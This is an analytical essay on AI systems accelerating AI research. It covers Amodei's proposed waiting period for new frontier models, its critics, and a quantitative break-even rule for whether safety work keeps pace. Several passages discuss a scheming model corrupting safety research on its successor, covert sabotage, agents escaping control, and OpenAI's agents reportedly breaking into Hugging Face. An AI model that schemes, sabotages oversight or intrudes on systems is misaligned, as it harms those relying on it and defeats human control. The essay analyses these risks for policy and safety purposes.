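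The essay also describes a rule for Anthropic's researchers. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

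The wait guarantees people a minimum time to check each model before it starts work on its successor. In the meantime, capabilities researchers carry on with the previous model. How far this holds them back depends on how often new models arrive:

| Time between new models | Generations behind, on average, with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
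| Three months | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Six weeks | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

A fixed waiting period becomes stricter as AI progress speeds up, which is what Amodei wants from a control rod. If new models arrived every six weeks, a 90-day wait would keep capabilities teams about two model generations behind safety teams.

At the present pace, the loss from waiting to use a new model is modest. If the previous model gives half the uplift of the newest one, researchers restricted to it find better methods about 70% as fast, like the competitor using Mythos 5. For each new model, they would lose about four days of research on methods with a 14-day wait and about 26 days with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is a far bigger sacrifice than its 14-day rule.

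### What the exemption does and where it could fail

Safety frameworks classify a model by what it can do, but Amodei's exemption classifies work by its purpose. Under the exemption, a safety researcher can have a new model write her experiments on the first day, while a capabilities researcher with nearly identical code has to wait. If the new model doubles uplift, safety teams have twice the help that capabilities teams have during the wait. This partly offsets the advantage that capabilities research gets from being easier to score.

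The advantage is temporary because the results remain usable after the wait ends. If a safety team uses the new model to build a better way of catching cheating on training tasks, capabilities teams can use the same tool to train a stronger model. Safety research still gets a head start, but some of its findings will speed up development of the next generation of models.

Anthropic also decides for itself which work is exempt, as Tech Trenches complained. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions, and Mother Jones reports that the company is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. But that access depends on company policy, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies are already giving less access than they promised because they have trade secrets to protect.

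A second problem is deciding when a model is new. A developer could keep training a finished model in small steps and argue that no single version advances the frontier enough to start the waiting period. It could also let researchers use a model before training officially ends. Anthropic has little reason to cheat on a rule it chose freely, but a legally required 90-day wait would give companies a strong reason to define "new" narrowly. Congress would need a measurable trigger, such as a minimum gain on a set of benchmarks, but gains are hard to measure when scores are already near the maximum.

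The exemption may also let a new model do safety research before people have had time to study it. Safety researchers help decide how a company will train and test its next model, so a scheming model could do more damage there than by writing poor training code. Davidson wants companies to rule out this kind of corruption of successors before they go past his warning signs. Anthropic could reduce the danger by splitting the exemption, so that people first study the new model and let it do safety research only after it passes their tests. But safety teams would then lose part of their head start.

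### Whether AI that helps build AI is a special hazard

Earlier in November, Dean Ball argued in *Iron Makes Iron*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that people were treating an ordinary feature of technology as a threat. Ball works at OpenAI but writes that he speaks only for himself. He uses "weak recursion" to describe a technology helping to make more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make iron, or railways carried the materials for laying more track. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and builds its own successor without people, which Ball says has never happened, as far as anyone knows.

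Ball supports laws that would keep people in actual control of AI development, but he sees almost no evidence that strong recursion has begun. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did most of the specifying. He also sees large costs in restricting weak recursion. Skills that could help someone make a dangerous chemical also help to design new materials and medicines, and every leading company's safety plan relies on AI to monitor agents, secure its computers and do alignment research. He compares the danger to what happened in the climate movement, which in his view went from opposing carbon emissions to treating energy use itself as wrong.

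Ball's distinction is useful, but the case for treating research skills as dangerous doesn't depend on strong recursion. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than ever before and make the best systems much riskier. The historical examples also involve slower change. Better iron did not cut the time to the next improvement from years to months, so nobody had to worry about whether precautions could keep up.

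The boundary between the two kinds is also gradual, as shown by the growing share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. If a law applied only once a model could build its successor unaided, people would already be out of practice at doing the work by the time it took effect.

Ball also points out that METR's finding about training compute excludes the compute that runs Anthropic's agents, which has grown enormously. He is right that this makes the acceleration depend on money. But a company buys AI labour by running agents, so that compute is hard to count as an alternative to automation.

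Ball's objection is stronger against thresholds than against the waiting period. Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling caused by AI counts no matter how closely people supervise the agents, so the company could cross the threshold through weak recursion alone. The waiting period doesn't ban weak recursion, and it exempts the safety uses he most wants to protect.

### Objections to a legal wait

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that rules suited to companies with large legal teams let established companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Tech Trenches similarly argues that Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, can easily pay for government tests, a resident evaluator and a 90-day wait,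 while a smaller company trying to catch up would face the same costs with much less money.

This objection to the testing requirements is fair, but it is a weak argument against the wait. If Congress copied Anthropic's rule, only models that advance the frontier would have to wait, so the rule would slow the leader but not a follower that hadn't caught up. A fixed period also gives officials little discretion. Le Pogam's worry applies more to the agency's power to extend the wait, and to another of Amodei's proposals, which would let the government block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

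Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants a strict law. Tech Trenches cites a draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that the company had been promoting in Congress. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state rules. In his essay, Amodei instead calls for federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits on the same day, with no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

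Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz supports requiring risk reports and keeping companies liable for harm, but he doubts that any rule could stop an unwilling company from writing a report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already keeps a framework for complying with California's law that is separate from its own policy. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic concludes that it can't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why the company would notice in time. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every developer.

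The remaining objection is competition. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November while Anthropic was holding its next one back. A federal law would cover Google but not Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. On the earlier assumptions, an American developer would lose about 53 days of methods research a year to a 90-day wait if it finished a model every six months, and about 107 days if it finished one every three months. If Chinese companies kept the pace the Americans would have had without the wait, a six-month lead would last more than three years in the first case and less than two in the second. The Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat too, since they would have less to copy. Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills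 that would restrain Chinese developers in other ways.

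## What decides whether the harm or the benefit is larger

Waiting periods, extra agents for safety teams and a long lead all help safety work keep up with capabilities. Whether they help enough depends on how fast capabilities are improving and how much of the safety work AI can speed up. A simple rule combines these quantities, but it is only an illustration, and most of the numbers in it are guesses.

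### A break-even rule

Let *a* be the acceleration of AI capabilities, *c* the share of safety work that is calendar-bound, and *m* the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Suppose that at the old pace, developers would have finished the safety work exactly when a dangerous capability arrived. The acceleration leaves them 1/*a* of that time. The calendar-bound share takes as long as ever, and the rest takes 1/*m* as long as it used to. The work still fits if

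c + (1 − c)/m ≤ 1/a

If the left side is smaller than the right, developers finish with time to spare, and the research skill has given them more spare time than they had before. If the left side is larger, the skill has left them short of time. When none of the work is calendar-bound, the rule reduces to *m* ≥ *a*, so safety research has to speed up by at least as much as capabilities.

In the 24-month example, a trial that nobody can shorten takes nine months, so *c* is 0.375. If AI progress goes twice as fast, the right side is 0.5, or 12 months. The trial leaves three of those months for work that used to take 15, so *m* has to be at least 5. Once *a* exceeds 1/*c*, about 2.7, the trial alone takes longer than the time available, and no value of *m* is enough.

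The table gives the speed-up needed in the rest of the work for other values:

| Calendar-bound share | Needed if progress is 1.4 times as fast | Needed at twice the pace | Needed at three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3 | 9 |
| 37.5% | 1.8 | 5 | Impossible |
| 50% | 2.3 | Impossible | Impossible |

Nobody has measured *c*, and at a doubled pace the answer depends heavily on it. If *c* is a quarter, safety research has to go three times as fast to keep up, and if *c* is a half, it can't keep up at all.

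The result also depends on whether the work would have been finished in time at the old pace. If the same mix of work took 20 months instead of 24, *m* would have to reach only 2.8 at a doubled pace. If it took 30 months, *m* would have to reach 25. Christiano doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, which suggests that the work was already running late.

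### How fast capabilities are improving

The acceleration is the best measured of the three quantities, though METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers most of the table. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez reports a lower estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Judging by the benchmark scores and allowing for that jump, Ord thinks progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. With that figure, safety research in the example would have to speed up by a factor of 1.8 instead of 5.

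Ord's reading of the scores is fair, but Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on them. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used public data to check whether Anthropic had merely been catching up with its competitors. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and has since said he was seriously wrong. These changes of mind are some evidence for METR's result, but apart from Tadepalli's check they rest largely on trust in METR.

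The rule treats *a* as constant, which overstates the time available if the pace rises. Rodriguez reports that METR can't rule out much faster progress within six months. Suppose the pace is double the old one for six months and then four times the old one. The first six months cover 12 of the 24 months of progress, and the remaining 12 take three months. The dangerous capability then arrives after nine months, which is as long as the trial takes, leaving no time for the rest of the work.

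Forecasts of a sustained threefold acceleration are less reliable than measurements of the present. In a pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, superforecasters put the chance of such an acceleration at 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they were asked to assume that AI systems outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month.

### How much safety research speeds up

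*m* is much harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring it by giving agents and human researchers the same problems. But they compared the quality of the methods each side found within a time limit, and measuring *m* requires comparing how long each side takes to reach the same result. They also chose failures that a program could score, and *m* is probably highest for that part of safety work.

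There are only guesses about the rest. Davidson expects AI to speed up mathematics and coding most, philosophy and strategy less, and science and technology least, because they depend on slow experiments. If he is right, conceptual alignment work would benefit more than work that depends on physical experiments. But his ranking is about how fast AI can do the work, and people may take a long time to check philosophical arguments. In the earlier example, where a researcher needs 30 hours to check a 100-hour study, *m* can't exceed 3.3. Even with *m* at 3.3, safety work keeps up with a doubled pace only if *c* is below about 29%, or less than seven of the 24 months.

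Giving safety researchers the same uplift as everyone else may not be enough either. If they had the uplift of about ten that Cotra estimates for Anthropic's researchers, and their work depended equally on labour and experiment compute, their research would go only 3.2 times as fast. For it to go five times as fast, labour's exponent in the Cobb-Douglas function would have to be about 0.7 instead of 0.5. Safety research might meet that condition, since Wehner rated most of its areas as short of labour rather than compute, but his ratings are rough judgements.

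Anthropic may already have better numbers, because the list of METR's data that Mowshowitz quotes includes internal surveys of uplift by team.

### What reallocation changes

Developers can raise *m* by giving safety teams more agents. If labour and experiment compute count equally and the compute stays fixed, doubling safety's share of AI labour makes the research about 1.4 times as fast. If *m* is 4 in the 24-month example at a doubled pace, the work takes 12.75 months, about three weeks too long. Doubling the safety teams' agents raises *m* to about 5.7 and shortens the work to 11.7 months, which is just in time. Doubling the experiment compute as well would raise *m* to 8.

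Moving agents to safety also takes them away from capabilities research. By Anthropic's July figure, safety used 12% of the compute in its AI-driven research. If agents were divided in the same proportion, doubling safety's share to 24% would leave capabilities teams with about 86% of the labour they had before. On Cotra's assumptions, they would find better methods 7% more slowly, and overall progress would slow from 2 times the old pace to 1.9. The dangerous capability would arrive about 20 days later, and the *m* needed would fall from 5 to about 4.1.

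The transfer therefore helps from both directions, though the second benefit disappears if a competitor reaches the dangerous capability first.

Assigning more agents to safety work that is limited by calendar time can't make it finish sooner. If AI research is running at three times its old pace, moving every agent in the company to safety would therefore help with this work only by slowing capabilities research.

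### What a lead adds

A developer that can stop improving its models for some months without losing its lead adds those months to the time available. In the 24-month example, they reduce the speed-up needed a great deal:

| Months the developer can wait | Speed-up needed at twice the pace | Speed-up needed at three times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Impossible |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 3 |
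| 12 | 1 (none) | 1.4 |

A three-month lead halves what safety researchers have to achieve when the pace of research doubles. That helps them more than the developer could by giving them twice as many agents. Researchers have measured leads only roughly, by comparing the benchmark scores of released models. The months in the table must also be counted at the competitor's current speed.

Some people argue that a careful developer should save its lead until the last moment, because its agents will then be most useful for safety research. The table supports this argument to the extent that *m* rises over time. Critics reply that stopping then means a certain commercial loss, while continuing means only a possible catastrophe, and that a company under such pressure is unlikely to weigh the two sensibly. A developer could instead use the same months to go more slowly throughout, which would let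 it deal with alignment problems as they appear, but with weaker agents.

### How much research a lead could buy

Lukas Finnveden, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much alignment research a cautious group of developers could do during such a wait. In his scenario, they keep pace with competitors until going further would create a significant risk of AI taking over, then stop improving their models and put everything into alignment. He measured the labour in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

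1. The group trains its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023.
2. Afterwards the same chips can run enough copies to produce about 20 million tokens a second.
3. Finnveden assumes that 100 tokens produce as much alignment progress as a human researcher does in one second.
4. Each copy produces about 50 tokens a second. If ten copies working in parallel stand in for one researcher, they do five seconds of her work every second.
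5. A person works about eight hours in 24 and the copies never stop, so they do 15 months of her work in a month.

He concluded that each month of lead would be worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. But his own inputs, 20 million tokens a second in total and 500 for each simulated researcher, would support 40,000 researchers. He seems to have allowed for the copies' longer working day when he calculated their speed but not when he calculated their number. He also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute over four months, which would support about 100 times as many copies, or 1.5 million researchers on his count.

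This labour would shorten the research in the 24-month example but not the nine-month trial. If each step of the 15 months of research depends on the last, 15,000 researchers could finish sooner than one only by working faster. At 15 times human speed, the research would take one month. The trial brings the total to ten months, which fits within the 12 available at a doubled pace. At three times the old pace, the developers have eight months, so they would still need a two-month lead.

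Finnveden admitted that he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens for a second of research. If the true figure were 1,000, the group would get a tenth of the labour. One reader added that such a model would also be harder to build, because it would have to produce at least 50,000 tokens between training signals. He also warned that thieves who took the model could wipe out the whole lead at once, and that a group might struggle to pay for huge training runs while keeping the results off the market.

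Human supervision could be an even tighter limit. By Finnveden's count, a one-month lead gives a group 225,000 researcher-months of work. If checking took a tenth as long as doing the work, the group would need 22,500 full-time reviewers. Agents are already used in large numbers, and Anthropic had about 30,000 running at any one time in August 2026. Nobody has measured how many tokens a safe model needs to replace a second of an alignment researcher's time.

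### Whether the results can be trusted

The break-even rule counts safety work as done when the agents finish it, even if it contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues worry about an overall safety assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. Such an assessment is worse than a late one, because a developer that wrongly believes its safety work is complete will go ahead when it could have used its lead to wait.

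Finnveden drew a related distinction between what is safe and what people can be confident is safe. A developer may have an agent that would do honest alignment research but be unable to rely on it, because the developer can't tell it from a scheming one. The useful value of *m* is then the speed at which people can establish that results are right. Zinner quotes a public offering document in which Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of its work. That would reduce the useful *m* while the agents were producing more.

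Checking more carefully makes the results more reliable but lowers *m*. Having agents do the checking avoids this trade-off only if they make different errors from the agents that did the research.

### Whether the useful skill arrives before the danger

The rule also assumes that agents can do useful safety research before they become dangerous. Finnveden distinguished capabilities that are dangerous only when careless developers build or release them from those that are dangerous even when cautious developers use the best available alignment methods. The first kind determines how much time the world has to prepare, and the second determines how capable an agent a careful developer can safely use. Agents would help most if they became good researchers long before they gained capabilities of the second kind.

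In 2025, Thomas Kwa listed ways he might be wrong about when to pause AI development. One was that AI might pose a significant risk before it sped up research much, which would require developers to pause early. He thought the evidence mostly ruled this out. Another participant in the discussion thought it was the most likely outcome, and said the harmlessness of existing systems was little evidence about a system that could double the speed of research on aligning superintelligence.

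Kwa replied that AI systems were improving at software engineering and mathematics faster than they were becoming misaligned or better at covert sabotage. He concluded that serious danger would arrive by the time research doubled in speed only if misalignment and the ability to sabotage both jumped suddenly. He conceded that tests of alignment were poor and that models might start reasoning in a form people can't read. He said he would change his mind if models' research taste stopped improving while their misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious.

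Later events partly support Kwa. He has since estimated that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low. Research taste does not appear to have stalled either, since newer Claude models were better than older ones at suggesting the next step when researchers had taken a wrong turn. But misbehaviour has become more serious. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face. This is arguably one of the two signs that Kwa said would change his mind.

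The other participant's objection still stands, because it concerned alignment research and nobody has shown that AI has doubled the speed of that work. A third participant doubted that models had any research creativity, citing their failures on the hardest problems in the 2024 and 2025 International Mathematical Olympiads. That evidence is out of date, since Rodriguez notes that in 2026 AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. The third participant also raised a worse possibility, that misalignment and creativity might emerge together. Developers would then have no period in which agents were creative enough to do the research and still safe to use.

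Kwa also listed the possibility that people would still have to do safety research after AI had automated capabilities research, because safety research is harder to verify. In that case, *m* in the rule is 1, and any acceleration leaves safety work short of time.

### Classifying by skill, by use or by holder

If *a* exceeds 1/*c* and no developer has a lead, safety work can't finish in time however a company assigns its agents, so the skill itself increases risk. If *m* is close to the value needed, moving agents between teams can determine whether safety work finishes in time, and the effect depends on what people use the skill for. If only a developer with a lead can finish the work in time, the effect depends on who has the skill.

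Few of the people in this debate give numbers for *c* or *m*. The classifications in the table follow from what they say about speed, allocation and competition, and some of them might put it differently:

| Who | What they expect | Classification that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen | Capabilities speed up much more than alignment | By skill |
| Wehner | Most capabilities areas speed up tenfold before most safety areas | By skill |
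| Carlsmith | Agents can do alignment research before they can escape, if developers hold capabilities back | By use |
| OpenAI | An automated researcher can also do safety research, though safety may not keep pace | By use |
| Amodei | A short wait, with safety work exempt, gives safety teams a head start | By use |
| McCandlish | Details of the speed-up would help other developers go faster | By holder |
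| Christiano | Developers that can't prevent theft may be unable to stop | By holder |

Lermen and Wehner both rely on the gap between capabilities and safety being large, but neither has measured it. People who classify the capability by its use rely on developers putting enough agents on safety, but the only company that has published a figure reports a small share. McCandlish accepts that acceleration is dangerous in general, writing in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that it "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". His case for withholding the details therefore depends on Anthropic being a safer holder of them than its competitors.

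Finnveden thought that AI's effect on alignment should be good news to anyone who had considered only its effect on capabilities, but he said he didn't know how the two effects together changed the chance of catastrophe.

Amodei also classifies partly by holder in his second essay, where he writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and that the right choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers could make the risks much worse. But he objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence too when it builds ever more capable systems to set an example. He also argues that a company could set the same example from second place. Under the rule, a careful developer with a lead gains months in which to wait, but if its progress drives competitors to move faster, it raises *a* for them and loses some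 of those months.
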